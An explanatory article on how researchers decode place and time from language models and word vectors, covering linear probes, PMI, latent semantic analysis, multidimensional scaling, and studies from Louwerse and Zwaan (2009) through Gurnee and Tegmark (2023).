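# Geographic and Temporal Maps Decoded from Text-Trained Language Models

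## What it means to decode a place or a date from a language model

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, trained to predict the next piece of a text from what comes before it. Some of these models train only on text, without maps or photographs, although the text mentions places, dates and occasionally coordinates. Researchers can still decode a place or a date from such a model, which means estimating where a named place lies, or when a named person died, by applying a simple formula to the numbers the model computes while it processes the name. Some researchers see this as evidence of something like a map and a timeline inside the model, while others see only traces of which words tend to appear together in writing.

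In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) passed 39,585 place names, including St. Peter's Basilica, through Llama-2, a family of text-trained models. For each name, they saved the list of numbers that the model had computed by the end of the name, multiplied each number by a weight and added up the products. One set of weights gives an estimate of latitude and another gives longitude. For St. Peter's Basilica, the method succeeds to the extent that the two sums are close to its actual coordinates, about 41.9 degrees north and 12.5 degrees east. For a historical figure such as Dante Alighieri, a single sum estimates the year of death.

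Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the procedure with the smallest Llama-2 model. Half of the estimated locations were within about 760 kilometres of the true location, a little more than the distance from Rome to Munich. For people who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000, half of the estimated years of death were within 84 years of the true year.

### From a name to a list of numbers

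Before a model processes a text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones. Barenholtz found that the tokenizer for Pythia, another family of openly released models, split 97% of the names into more than one token, with a median of three.

The model looks up a starting vector, an ordered list of numbers, for each token. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in the smallest Llama-2. Each layer has two parts: attention, which carries information from one token's vector to another's, and a multilayer perceptron, which works on each token's vector separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes a new list of numbers from it and adds that list to what was there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. For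 one token, after layer L, it is

x(L) = x(0) + [a(1) + m(1)] + … + [a(L) + m(L)]

where x(0) is the token's starting vector and a(k) and m(k) are what attention and the multilayer perceptron added at layer k. After the last layer, the model converts the total into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores give the probabilities of the next token.

An activation here is the residual stream for one token at one layer, a list of 4,096 numbers in the smallest Llama-2 model and 8,192 in the largest. Gurnee and Tegmark took the activation at the last token of each name because attention in these models draws only on the current token and earlier ones, so no earlier position can reflect the whole name. The layer also matters because the token "Park" enters the model with the same starting vector in "Fenway Park" and "Hyde Park". The two activations can differ only after attention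 has brought in information from "Fenway" or "Hyde", so no formula could tell Boston from London before then.

### Co-occurrence, PMI and word vectors

Much of the argument about decoding turns on a far simpler kind of statistic. Two words co-occur when they appear near each other, within a window of a few words whose size the researcher chooses. Raw counts mislead, since a common word turns up near everything. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing the observed frequency of a pair with the frequency that chance would produce:

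PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

Here P(a, b) is the probability of finding a and b together in a window, and P(a) and P(b) are the probabilities of finding each word. If "Rome" has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and "basilica" 1 in 10,000, the pair would have a probability of 1 in 10 million if the words were independent. If the pair actually occurs 1 time in 100,000, the ratio of the actual probability to the expected one is 100, and the PMI, which is the natural logarithm of that ratio, is about 4.6. A PMI of zero means that the words occur together as often as expected by chance, and a negative value means that they do so less often.

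The measure has a weakness that affects obscure places. Singh (2024), in *Natural Language Processing*, a set of university lecture slides, gives the example of two words that each have a probability of one in a million. By chance, they would appear together once in a trillion pairs, and no ordinary collection of text is large enough to show whether the true rate is lower.

A table of PMI values for every pair of words would be enormous, so researchers compress it. Methods such as word2vec and GloVe give each word a short vector, typically of 300 numbers, learned from co-occurrence. Levy and Goldberg (2014) showed in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* that, for word2vec's skip-gram method, multiplying a word's vector by a context word's vector, entry by entry, and adding up the products gives approximately their PMI minus a constant.

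These are static word vectors, so each word has the same vector in every sentence. Barenholtz's example is "sharp", which has one vector for both "a sharp pain" and "a sharp suit". For a name of several words, he averages the vectors, which discards word order. He argues that such vectors can still carry information about place and time, because texts about places in one region share vocabulary for language, culture and weather, and texts about people of one era share that era's vocabulary. Rough maps drawn from co-occurrence counts date back to 2009.

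Vectors with hundreds or thousands of entries can't be drawn, so researchers often reduce them to their principal components. The first principal component is the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. The second is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. This calculation uses no geographic coordinates, so if the first two components of a set of city vectors put northern cities at the top and eastern cities on the right, that layout was already prominent in the vectors. For static word vectors, the layout could also be traced to the PMI table. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) builds on a result that ties the principal components, in order, to the strongest patterns in a matrix approximately equal to that table.

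### Fitting a probe and testing it

A linear probe, unlike principal components, depends on known coordinates. In a simplified model whose activations have two numbers instead of 4,096, the name of a city might produce the activation (2, 1). If the probe's weights for latitude are (20, 8), it computes 2 × 20 + 1 × 8 = 48. If the city is Paris, at 48.86 degrees north, the estimate is 0.86 degrees, or about 95 kilometres, too far south. A second pair of weights, applied to the same activation, would give the longitude. Real probes usually also add a constant.

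The weights come from examples. The researcher collects names with known coordinates and puts their activations in a table A, one row per name, and the coordinates in a table Y. Ridge regression then finds the table of weights W that makes the following quantity as small as possible:

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The first term is the sum of squared errors. The second is a penalty on large weights, whose strength the researcher sets through the number λ. The minimum has an exact solution,

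W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹ AᵀY

in which Aᵀ is A with rows and columns exchanged and I is the identity matrix. With only one activation number a per name and one target y, this reduces to w = Σay / (Σa² + λ). Take two names with activations 1 and 2 and latitudes 10 and 20. With λ = 0 the weight is 50 / 5 = 10, and the fit is perfect. With λ = 5 the weight drops to 5, and the estimates fall to 5 and 10.

A probe with thousands of weights can fit accidents of the particular names in its sample. The penalty limits this by keeping the weights small, though the probe then fits the known examples less closely. Gurnee and Tegmark chose λ by leave-one-out cross-validation, which leaves out each training name in turn, fits a probe on the rest, and scores each candidate λ by how well the probes predict the places or dates of the names left out.

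Researchers fit a probe on some names and score it on others because a probe with more weights than examples can usually reproduce any list of numbers, including random ones. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, describes a control that Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019. They assigned random labels to the words, fit the probe again, and subtracted its accuracy on the random labels from its accuracy on the real ones. The difference tended to be large for linear probes and small for more flexible ones, which is an argument for keeping the formula simple.

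If the data are split at random, Lyon may be in the test set while Paris and Marseille are in the training set, so a probe can score well on Lyon even if the activation only indicates "France". A stricter test leaves a whole country, continent or century (a held-out group) out of the fitting.

Two measures summarise how well the estimates match. The first, R², is the share of the variation in the true values that the estimates account for:

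R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where y is a true value, ŷ the estimate and ȳ the mean of the true values. Spearman's rank correlation compares only the order of the estimates with the order of the true values, and runs from −1 for a complete reversal to 1 for a perfect match. Three cities at latitudes 10, 30 and 50 show the difference:

| Estimated latitudes | R² | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
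| 20, 30, 40 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 30, 30, 30 | 0 | undefined, since all are tied |
| 60, 70, 80 | −5.25 | 1 |

The last row has the cities in the right order but in the wrong place. Its R² is negative because guessing the mean latitude for every city would have been more accurate. A high R² does not guarantee precision either, because latitudes and longitudes vary so much across the world that errors of several hundred kilometres lower it only slightly. For example, the small Llama-2 model with the median error of 760 kilometres had an R² of about 0.9.

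### Decodable, arranged, used

A successful probe can prompt three claims of increasing strength. The weakest is that location is decodable, meaning that a probe can recover it for names that were not used to fit the probe. A stronger claim is that the activations are arranged like a map or a timeline, so that neighbouring cities have neighbouring activations and distances between activations follow distances on the ground or in years. The strongest is that the model's predictions of words depend on that arrangement. To say that a model has an internal map is to make both the second and third claims.

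Decodability can hold without either of the others. Suppose a model's activation for a place consists of three numbers that only label its country, with (1, 0, 0) for anywhere in Norway, (0, 1, 0) for Italy and (0, 0, 1) for Kenya. A probe with latitude weights (62, 42, 0) puts Bergen at 62, Florence at 42 and Nairobi at 0. The true latitudes, to the nearest degree, are 60, 44 and −1, so R² is above 0.99 on these three cities, even if the probe was not trained on any of them.

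But these activations contain no map. Any two of the three labels are the same distance apart, √2, so Norway is exactly as far from Italy as it is from Kenya. The north–south order exists only in the probe's weights, which were fitted to latitudes that the researcher supplied. If the same probe were fitted to international dialling codes, it would return 47, 39 and 254 without error, but nobody would conclude that the model had arranged the countries by dialling code. Gurnee and Tegmark raised the possibility that their own probes had learned the map from the supplied coordinates in this way.

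Such a model also doesn't have to use latitude for anything. It might continue "People in Bergen speak" with "Norwegian" because the first number, the country label, is 1. The model never computes 62 or compares one latitude with another.

Probes can also recover information that a real network does not need for its task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences whose main verb was in the past tense. Tense could not help with the task, because it never varied. Probes still recovered the tense of new sentences with an accuracy of 78 to 83%, where guessing gives 50%, and did about as well on networks trained on mixed tenses. Much of the information came from the GloVe word vectors that the networks started from. When the simplest network started from random vectors instead,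 accuracy fell from 84 to 60%. Location could enter a language model in a similar way, as a by-product of word statistics. But the comparison is limited, because these were small networks and the experiment made tense useless on purpose, whereas knowing roughly where a place is plausibly helps to predict the words that follow its name.

Belinkov traces the gap to the fact that researchers fit the probe after training the model. The probe's success therefore shows a correlation, but not whether the model uses the information in its predictions. In *Representation in large language models* (2025), the philosopher Cameron Yetman makes a related distinction using a street map of Toronto. The map carries information about both the streets and the ink available where it was printed, but it represents the streets because he can navigate by it. If he could only use it to soak up spilled milk, it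 would still carry information about the streets, but he could not exploit it. Yetman also distinguishes mere correlation, as between smoke and fire, from the structural correspondence between a map and a city. The country labels above have only correlation.

Testing whether the model uses the decoded information therefore requires an intervention, a deliberate change to the activations while the model is running. The effect on the model's output has to match what researchers think the activations represent. If a change moves the probe's estimate from Rome towards Oslo, the model's predicted words should also shift to fit a place farther north. A general drop in prediction quality would be weak evidence, since damage to almost any important part of the network could cause one.

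## Maps from word co-occurrence counts, 2009 to 2014

The rough maps of 2009 came from psychology research by Max Louwerse of the University of Memphis and Rolf Zwaan of Erasmus University Rotterdam, who wanted to know whether people could pick up geography by reading about other things. Psychologists had already shown that readers can build a mental map of a convention centre or a neighbourhood from a description of routes through it. But according to their paper, *Language Encodes Geographical Information* (2009), nobody had studied what language contributes to knowledge of places too far apart for route directions.

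They proposed that "cities that are located together are debated together", so Memphis should appear more often with Nashville, which is in the same state, than with Chicago. They also expected writers to mention large cities more often than small ones. If both ideas were right, word counts from ordinary news stories should yield a map of American cities and an estimate of their sizes.

They used a list of the 50 largest cities in the United States that mistakenly included Colorado Springs, Mesa and Louisville instead of San Juan, Pittsburgh and Toledo. The text came from random samples of the *Wall Street Journal*, the *New York Times* and the *Los Angeles Times* from 1994 to 1996, with three to five million words from each newspaper.

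### Latent semantic analysis

In a sample this small, two cities may never share a paragraph, even if they would in a larger one. Louwerse and Zwaan therefore compared the contexts in which the cities occurred, using latent semantic analysis (LSA), which predates word2vec and also gives each word a static vector.

LSA begins with a table that has one row per word and one column per paragraph. For the *New York Times*, the table had 53,263 rows and 35,299 columns. Each cell holds the number of times the word occurs in the paragraph. LSA then replaces each count with its logarithm, so that a tenth mention adds less than the first, and gives a low weight to words spread evenly over all paragraphs, such as "the".

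The next step, singular value decomposition, rewrites the table A as a product of three tables:

A = UΣVᵀ

Σ contains the singular values, which measure the strength of each independent pattern in the table. U shows how strongly each word takes part in each pattern, and V does the same for each paragraph. Louwerse and Zwaan kept only the 300 strongest patterns, which left 300 numbers for each word.

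Discarding the weak patterns links words that never occur together. Suppose that three paragraphs contain these words:

| | Paragraph 1 | Paragraph 2 | Paragraph 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memphis | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Nashville | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Tennessee | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Seattle | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ferry | 0 | 0 | 1 |

LSA measures the similarity of two vectors by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. In this table, the row for Memphis has a cosine of 0 with the rows for both Nashville and Seattle. The table's three patterns have singular values of √3, √2 and 1, and the weakest is the contrast between the Memphis paragraph and the Nashville paragraph. Removing it changes the rows for Memphis and Nashville to (0.5, 0.5, 0). Their cosine rises to 1 because both cities occur with "Tennessee", while the cosine of each with Seattle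 stays at 0.

### Multidimensional scaling

LSA gives a cosine similarity for each of the 1,225 pairs among 50 cities. Louwerse and Zwaan converted these similarities into distances, then used multidimensional scaling (MDS) to find the positions on a flat map that best reproduced those distances.

The principle works in one dimension too. Take three invented cities, with a distance of 1 between A and B, 2 between B and C, and 3 between A and C. The classical form of MDS squares each distance, subtracts the mean of its row and the mean of its column, adds the mean of the whole table and multiplies the result by −1/2. This gives:

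| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16/9 | 4/9 | −20/9 |
| B | 4/9 | 1/9 | −5/9 |
| C | −20/9 | −5/9 | 25/9 |

Every entry is the product of two positions, measured from the centre of the layout. The entry for A with itself is 16/9, so A is at either −4/3 or 4/3. If A is at −4/3, B is at −1/3 and C is at 5/3, which gives the correct distances of 1, 2 and 3. If A is at 4/3, B is at 1/3 and C is at −5/3. This mirror image fits equally well, so if the line runs north to south, the distances don't determine which end is north.

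Rotating the layout on a flat map by any angle also leaves every distance unchanged. Louwerse and Zwaan acknowledged that their method could not distinguish the real layout from one with north and south, or east and west, reversed.

Real similarities never fit a flat map exactly. The researchers used ALSCAL, a version of MDS that repeatedly moves the points until the fit stops improving. The maps accounted for 51 to 62% of the variation in the distances.

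### How close the maps came

Louwerse and Zwaan scored the maps with the correlation coefficient r, which is 1 when two sets of numbers rise together along a straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation. The square of r is the share of variation in one set that the other accounts for. They compared one axis of each map with true longitude and the other with true latitude. They then compared each whole map with the true map using bidimensional regression, which shifts, rotates and rescales one map to fit the other before computing r.

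| Source of the estimates | Longitude | Latitude | Whole map | Population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Wall Street Journal* | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| *New York Times* | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.84 |
| *Los Angeles Times* | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Web word sequences | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.32 | – |
| 28 students | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.51 |

All of these correlations were statistically significant, but the maps were crude. The best newspaper map accounted for 28% of the variation in the true locations, and the worst for 8%. The maps were generally less accurate for cities that the newspapers seldom mentioned.

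The population estimates were the number of times each newspaper mentioned a city, so they needed neither LSA nor MDS. They were much more accurate than the maps, although the number of mentions depends on more than a city's size. The *New York Times* sample contained "Boston" 1,679 times and "Chicago" 856 times, even though Chicago had nearly five times as many people.

Some of the geography could have come from the format of news stories. Many begin with the name of a city and its state, so LSA might have linked Memphis to Nashville only because "Tennessee" followed both. To check this, Louwerse and Zwaan counted only how often two city names appeared together, a measure called first-order co-occurrence. They used four- and five-word sequences drawn from a trillion words of text, about 250,000 times as much as in each newspaper sample. The results, in the fourth row of the table, were similar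 to those from the newspapers. The shared state name therefore can't be the whole explanation, though lists that group cities by region might be.

Louwerse and Zwaan also looked for latitude and longitude among the 300 numbers that LSA had produced for each city. The best single number for either coordinate correlated with it at 0.27 to 0.49, but it was a different number in each newspaper. They rejected this approach because a researcher would have to know the true coordinates to choose the right number. A linear probe also relies on known coordinates.

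The students in the last row, undergraduates from Memphis, marked the 50 cities on a sheet showing only a horizontal and a vertical line, then estimated each city's population. Their average estimates matched the true longitude and latitude better than any newspaper map did, though the whole-map scores did not differ significantly. Counts from the *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times* predicted population better than the students did.

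### China, the Middle East and Middle-earth

The next studies tested whether the result depended on English or on American cities. Louwerse, Hutchinson and Cai (2012), in *The Chinese Route Argument*, applied LSA and MDS to 86 megabytes of Chinese books on subjects such as history, philosophy and economics. For 48 of the largest cities in China, the correlation with actual location was 0.64 for latitude, 0.33 for longitude and 0.57 for the whole map. The average whole-map correlation in 1,000 simulations of chance was 0.13. The number of times a city was mentioned correlated with its population at 0.47.

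A correlation of 0.57 still allows large errors. In the published layout, Hong Kong is three times as far from Kowloon as it is from Lanzhou, although Kowloon is across the harbour and Lanzhou is about 1,800 kilometres away.

For 50 Middle Eastern cities in Arabic texts, the correlations were 0.41 for latitude, 0.57 for longitude, 0.53 for the whole map and 0.61 for population. Louwerse and colleagues describe the sample as cities in nine Arabic-speaking countries, excluding Saudi Arabia, but their published list includes Riyadh, Tehran and Kabul and no city in Egypt.

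The positions in that list cluster largely by country. Aleppo in Syria and Dammam in Saudi Arabia are about 1,600 kilometres apart, but they are at almost the same point on the map, close to most other Saudi and Syrian cities. Most Iraqi cities form a separate group, and nearly all the Iranian cities are apart from both groups. Since countries differ in latitude and longitude, these clusters can produce a fair correlation with true coordinates even if the counts contain little information about where a city is within its country.

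The study's title plays on the Chinese Room, a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. In it, someone who knows no Chinese handles Chinese symbols in a closed room, and however well he does it, he does not understand them. Psychologists who hold that words get their meaning from perception and action often cite the argument. Louwerse and colleagues replied that a reader who knows where Ürümqi is, and knows only that certain other Chinese words are city names, could work out where those cities are.

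Knowing the true position of one city is not enough to place the others. In the example with three invented cities, someone who knows where A is still can't tell on which side of it B and C lie. A flat map can be turned, flipped and rescaled, so fixing its layout takes three known cities that do not lie on one line. Louwerse and colleagues conceded that their estimates were only relative and that the reader must already know at least one location.

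Louwerse and Benesh (2012), in *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language*, found that co-occurrences of city names in J. R. R. Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings* and *The Hobbit* predicted where the cities lie on Tolkien's map of Middle-earth, the books' invented world. A story about a journey may be a favourable case, because the characters pass through neighbouring places one after another.

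Louwerse and Benesh also compared people who had read the books with people who had memorised a map of Middle-earth. The two groups gave similar estimates of where the cities lie, but the readers' estimates were closer to the positions calculated from co-occurrences, while the map learners' were closer to the actual positions.

### Adding known locations

The *New York Times* map had a whole-map correlation of 0.28, which was hard to reconcile with the suggestion that people learn geography from such statistics. In *Grounding the Ungrounded*, Recchia and Louwerse (2014) suspected that the settings caused the low correlation. They repeated the analysis of the 50 cities with larger samples from the same three newspapers, leaving out documents that mentioned none of the cities, and varied three settings one at a time.

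Document length mattered most. The average correlation across the newspapers ranged from 0.24 to 0.66 depending on the length cut-off, and was highest when the shortest documents were left out. About 20,000 documents were enough for a reasonably good map, and vectors of 200 numbers worked better than the usual 300. With the best settings, the correlation was above 0.6 for every newspaper. But Recchia and Louwerse chose those settings based on results for the same 50 cities, so some of the improvement may be due to chance.

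These maps used true coordinates only for scoring. In the next experiment, Recchia and Louwerse fixed 49 of the 50 cities at their true locations and used a version of MDS to place the remaining city according to its LSA similarities to the others. They repeated this for each city. The fixed cities kept the map from flipping or turning. The best average correlation rose only from 0.66 to 0.68, but the method became much less sensitive to the settings. For example, the correlation now stayed between 0.63 and 0.68 across all the cut-offs for document length.

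A simpler method gave the most accurate estimates. Recchia and Louwerse collected 1,283 American places with at least 20,000 inhabitants, excluding names that several places shared and names that were also ordinary words. They looked up the coordinates and computed the PMI between each of these places and each of the 50 cities, using the same collection of four- and five-word sequences as Louwerse and Zwaan. To locate a city, they took the k places with the highest PMI with it and found the place closest to all of them. They dropped any of these places more than 600 miles (about 970 kilometres) from this central place and averaged the latitudes and longitudes of the rest.

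With k between 1 and 20, the correlation with the true locations ranged from 0.78 to 0.91. The mean distance error was smallest when k was 10. Recchia and Louwerse mapped the errors at that setting but did not state the mean in miles or kilometres. The 600-mile limit is a rule for discarding neighbours, not a measure of accuracy.

They cautioned that this did not show PMI to be better than LSA, because the final method used far more text and far more known places. The method also resembles a probe, in that the researcher supplies the coordinates and the counts only indicate which labelled places are likely to be neighbours. A correlation of 0.91 is good evidence that text contains information about proximity, but it does not show that the text alone determines a map. In *Reconstructing Maps from Text* (2021), Avery, Goldstone and Jones investigated which co-occurrences such maps require.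 A mathematical account of why the maps arise followed in 2026.

### Do people use these cues?

The studies belong to a dispute about how words get their meaning. According to embodied theories, understanding a word means reactivating the perceptions and actions that go with it. Someone who reads "Beijing" may, for instance, picture a map of China with the city in the north-east. Louwerse's alternative, the symbol interdependency hypothesis, gives a role to relations between words as well. Tillman, Hutchinson and Louwerse (2013), in *Geographical Estimates are Explained by Perceptual Simulation and Language Statistics*, break it down into three claims:

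- Language encodes information about the perceived world.
- People rely on both language statistics and perceptual simulation.
- The task and the material determine which of the two dominates.

Recchia and Louwerse compare an embodied account with the symbol interdependency hypothesis, using the example of a reader who has never heard of Hayward and sees it mentioned in a passage with San Francisco, Berkeley and Oakland. On the embodied account, the reader gains even a vague idea of Hayward by picturing the scene, perhaps as a map of the bay. On the symbol interdependency hypothesis, the reader may only link the name to the other three and work out a location later if asked.

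The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou, a leading proponent of embodied theories, accepts that words become active before perceptual simulations do, and that people can complete some tasks using word associations alone. But he doesn't regard this as access to the meaning of a word. Louwerse and Connell (2011) similarly associate linguistic factors with shallow processing and embodied ones with deeper processing. Louwerse (2011) went further in *Symbol interdependency in symbolic and embodied cognition*, arguing that the distribution of words in language can explain experimental results that others attribute to perceptual simulation.

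Maps drawn from text can support the first of the three claims, but not the second. As Recchia and Louwerse point out, showing that someone could infer a location from co-occurrences does not show that people do so. Louwerse and Zwaan had some evidence that people do, because the newspaper maps correlated with the Memphis students' maps. They concluded that linguistic coding could account for 16 to 35% of the variation in where the students placed the cities.

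That figure is probably too high, since the students and the newspapers could agree because both resemble the real map. If this were the only reason, the correlation between them should be roughly the product of their separate correlations with the truth. For latitude in the *New York Times*, that product is 0.83 × 0.40, or about 0.33, but the observed correlation was 0.59. For longitude in the *Wall Street Journal*, the product is 0.49 and the observed correlation was 0.59. The observed correlation is higher in all six comparisons, by 0.09 to 0.26, so the students and the newspapers shared some distortions. These comparisons do not show whether the students acquired theirs by reading.

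Drawing a map also encourages people to picture one, so Tillman and colleagues showed 93 students pairs of American city names, asked whether the cities were close together, and timed each answer. Some students saw one name above the other, and the rest saw them side by side. Half of the arrangements matched geography, with the more northern city on top or the more western one on the left.

When the positions matched, the true difference in latitude or longitude helped to explain response times, but how often the two names occurred together in text did not. When the positions were reversed, both helped. Tillman and colleagues took this to mean that people fall back on language statistics when the locations are harder to picture. The evidence for the effect was modest, with p-values of 0.013 for vertical pairs and 0.044 for horizontal ones. The paper is also inconsistent about the effect of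 distance, linking larger distances to faster answers in the results section and to slower ones in the discussion.

Another research group, Gatti, Marelli and colleagues, later provided stronger evidence in *Spatial Representations Without Spatial Computations* (2022). They calculated a "linguistic latitude" for Italian cities by comparing how similar each city's static word vector was to those for "north" and "south". They then asked 43 Italian students which of two cities lay farther north. The difference in the cities' true latitudes was the better predictor of whether students answered correctly, while the difference in linguistic latitude better predicted how quickly they answered. However, linguistic latitude accounted for only 7% of the variation in response times, compared with 5% for true latitude.

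The same pattern appeared in a task closer to reading a map, in which 41 students decided which of two cities a red dot marked on an outline of Italy. Here linguistic coordinates predicted response times only slightly better, by a margin barely above the conventional threshold for preferring one statistical model to another. Both experiments also used the same 11 cities. Gatti and colleagues concluded that spatial knowledge and language experience probably interact when people form mental maps.

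## Coordinates from word vectors and early transformers, 2015 to 2022

A map made by multidimensional scaling has to be turned, flipped and stretched to fit the real one. From 2015, computational linguists instead used regression to predict true coordinates directly from static word vectors, as researchers later did with the activations of large language models.

The supplied coordinates settle which way is north, so the estimates are absolute positions in degrees. The regression can also choose which parts of a vector to use, whereas a cosine depends on all of them. Suppose that each city's vector has two numbers, one for how European its contexts are and one for how Spanish-speaking they are. Madrid is (1, 2), Mexico City (−1, 2) and Berlin (1, −2). The cosine between Madrid and Mexico City is 0.6 and the cosine between Madrid and Berlin is −0.6, so a map based on similarity puts Madrid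 closer to Mexico City. A regression for longitude can instead compute

47.5 × (first number) − 4.25 × (second number) − 43

which gives −4 for Madrid, −99 for Mexico City and 13 for Berlin, all correct to the nearest degree. It relies mostly on the first number.

In this example, two weights and a constant can match any three longitudes, including invented ones. A match on these three cities is therefore not evidence that the vectors encode geography, and the regression, like any probe, should be judged by how well it places cities left out of the fitting.

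### Freebase facts and word2vec

Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, fitted regressions to predict hundreds of facts about 260 countries and 1,645 cities from the word vectors of their names. The facts came from Freebase, a public database, and included latitude, fertility rate and World Bank membership. They used pretrained word2vec vectors of 1,000 numbers each, learned from 100 billion words of news.

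They rescaled every numerical fact to run from 0 to 1 and used logistic regression, which keeps its estimates in that range by passing the weighted sum z through the curve 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). They fitted the regressions on 60% of the places, chose the settings on another 20% and tested on the remaining 20%.

The regressions predicted latitude and longitude better than any other numerical facts about countries. When Gupta and colleagues ranked the countries by each coordinate, the typical error was about 18 places out of 260, or 7%. Guessing the mean for every country gave an error of 30%.

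The coordinates estimated by the regression predicted distances between test places better than the original vectors did. For cities, distances computed from the coordinates had a correlation of 0.88 with the true distances, while cosines between the original vectors had a correlation of −0.45. The cosine correlation is negative because closer cities have more similar vectors. For countries, the figures were 0.49 and −0.36.

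The difference in results between cities and countries may come partly from the random split. Most test cities have other cities from their country in the training set, while test countries have no equivalent advantage. The regression also had only 156 countries to learn from, compared with 987 cities, and the results do not separate these two explanations.

Some errors reflected cultural associations. In the original vectors, Mexican and Spanish cities were far more similar than the distance between them would suggest, and the regression reduced this effect but did not remove it. The regression also put Nauru and French Polynesia in the Indian Ocean, where Seychelles and Mauritius lie, and moved Central American countries towards South America.

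The regressions also predicted international dialling codes well, with a typical error of 12% of the list, against 27% for guessing the mean. Codes starting with 2 are mostly African, those starting with 3 belong to southern and eastern Europe, and those starting with 4 to western and northern Europe, so a vector that indicates a country's region also indicates its code. The regressions predicted ISO numeric country codes, which roughly follow alphabetical order, less accurately than guessing the mean. Latitude could be recoverable in the same indirect way as dialling codes.

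### Errors in kilometres

Konkol, Brychcín and colleagues (2017), in *Geographical Evaluation of Word Embeddings*, compared methods for producing word vectors by testing them against facts about the world instead of human judgements of similarity. They collected 440 cities with unambiguous one-word names, fitted a regression on 124 frequently mentioned ones chosen to cover the globe evenly, and tested it on the other 316.

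Longitude is an awkward target because it jumps from 180 to −180 degrees in the Pacific. Suva in Fiji, at 178 degrees east, is about 10 degrees from Apia in Samoa, at 172 degrees west, but a regression on longitude treats them as 350 degrees apart. Konkol and colleagues avoided this by turning each city into a point on a sphere of radius 1. For latitude φ and longitude λ, the point is

y = (cos φ cos λ, cos φ sin λ, sin φ)

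They fitted one weighted sum for each of the three numbers, with the same penalty on large weights as in ridge regression. They then rescaled each estimate w to length 1, which puts it back on the surface of the sphere. The error in kilometres is the angle between the estimated and true points, in radians, times the radius of the Earth:

g = 6,371 × arccos(w · y)

One degree of error is about 111 kilometres. The last column below gives the share of a city's ten nearest neighbours on the true map that are also among its ten nearest on the estimated map.

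| Vectors | Mean error (km) | Median error (km) | Neighbours recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSA | 1,437 | 1,159 | 42% |
| fastText | 1,686 | 1,429 | 34% |
| word2vec, five-word window | 1,985 | 1,642 | 27% |
| GloVe, 6 billion words | 2,604 | 2,116 | 22% |
| Random numbers | 10,040 | 10,422 | 3% |

The random vectors test whether the regression can locate cities without any information from text. With 300 numbers per city and only 124 training cities, the regression had enough weights to match the training cities exactly. But it placed new cities no better than chance, where the average distance between two random points on Earth is 10,007 kilometres, a quarter of the circumference. Any success with new cities must therefore come from information in the word vectors, though that information could be only each city's country or region.

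LSA, the oldest method in the table, did best. Konkol and colleagues pointed out that it uses whole documents, while the others use windows of a few words. The methods were also trained on different text, so the results don't isolate the effect of the method. The kind of text seemed to matter more than the amount, since one method had a lower error with 7 billion words from Wikipedia and news than with 58 billion words from the web.

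For most methods, the error was below 2,500 kilometres for about 90% of the cities, and much larger for some of the rest. Ambiguous names explained the large errors, while the number of times Wikipedia mentioned a city did not. Kobe shares its name with the basketball player Kobe Bryant, and Bismarck with the German chancellor. The more famous use of a name can dominate its static vector.

### BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 against word2vec

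A language model could in principle use context to tell Kobe the city from Kobe the basketball player. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, 2021) compared word2vec with five early transformers, which were GPT-2 and two sizes each of BERT and RoBERTa. GPT-2 learns by predicting the next word, while BERT and RoBERTa learn by filling in hidden words from the text on both sides.

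The data covered 249 countries and territories and 3,527 cities with at least 100,000 inhabitants. Liétard and colleagues put each name into three short sentences, such as "He lives in X", and averaged the activations for the name over the model's last four layers. They fitted two kinds of probe on 80% of the cities and tested them on the rest. One was a lasso regression, a linear probe whose penalty sets many weights to zero, and the other was a small neural network. As a control, they shuffled the coordinates among the places and refitted the probes.

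They also trained a small neural network to decide from the vectors of two countries whether the countries share a border.

| Model | City error, linear probe (km) | City error, small network (km) | Border accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 3,447 | 2,612 | 85% |
| BERT | 3,780 | 4,195 | 86% |
| BERT, large | 3,077 | 3,315 | 87% |
| RoBERTa | 4,148 | 4,278 | 82% |
| RoBERTa, large | 3,686 | 3,876 | 84% |
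| GPT-2 | 4,498 | 4,613 | 81% |
| Shuffled targets | about 6,900 | about 8,000 | about 50% |

All the models did much better than the shuffled control, but their errors were still thousands of kilometres. Liétard and colleagues described the estimates as fairly accurate to the continent but no more precise than that. Only the large BERT beat word2vec with the linear probe, and no transformer beat word2vec with the small network. In the border test, the same vectors appeared to contain much more geographic information. Liétard and colleagues took this as a warning against testing only local relations.

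In word2vec, the cosine between two cities averaged 0.51 if they were in the same country and 0.24 if they were in different countries. In GPT-2 the averages were 0.90 and 0.89, so scaling the cosines would have produced almost no map. The regression still recovered some location information from GPT-2, which shows how much the method of analysis can affect the result.

Liétard and colleagues concluded that language models encode limited geographic information, and that models which use context are not significantly better than word2vec. Because the larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa had lower errors than the smaller versions, they thought text might contain more geographic information than these models had extracted, though this inference is based on only two pairs of models.

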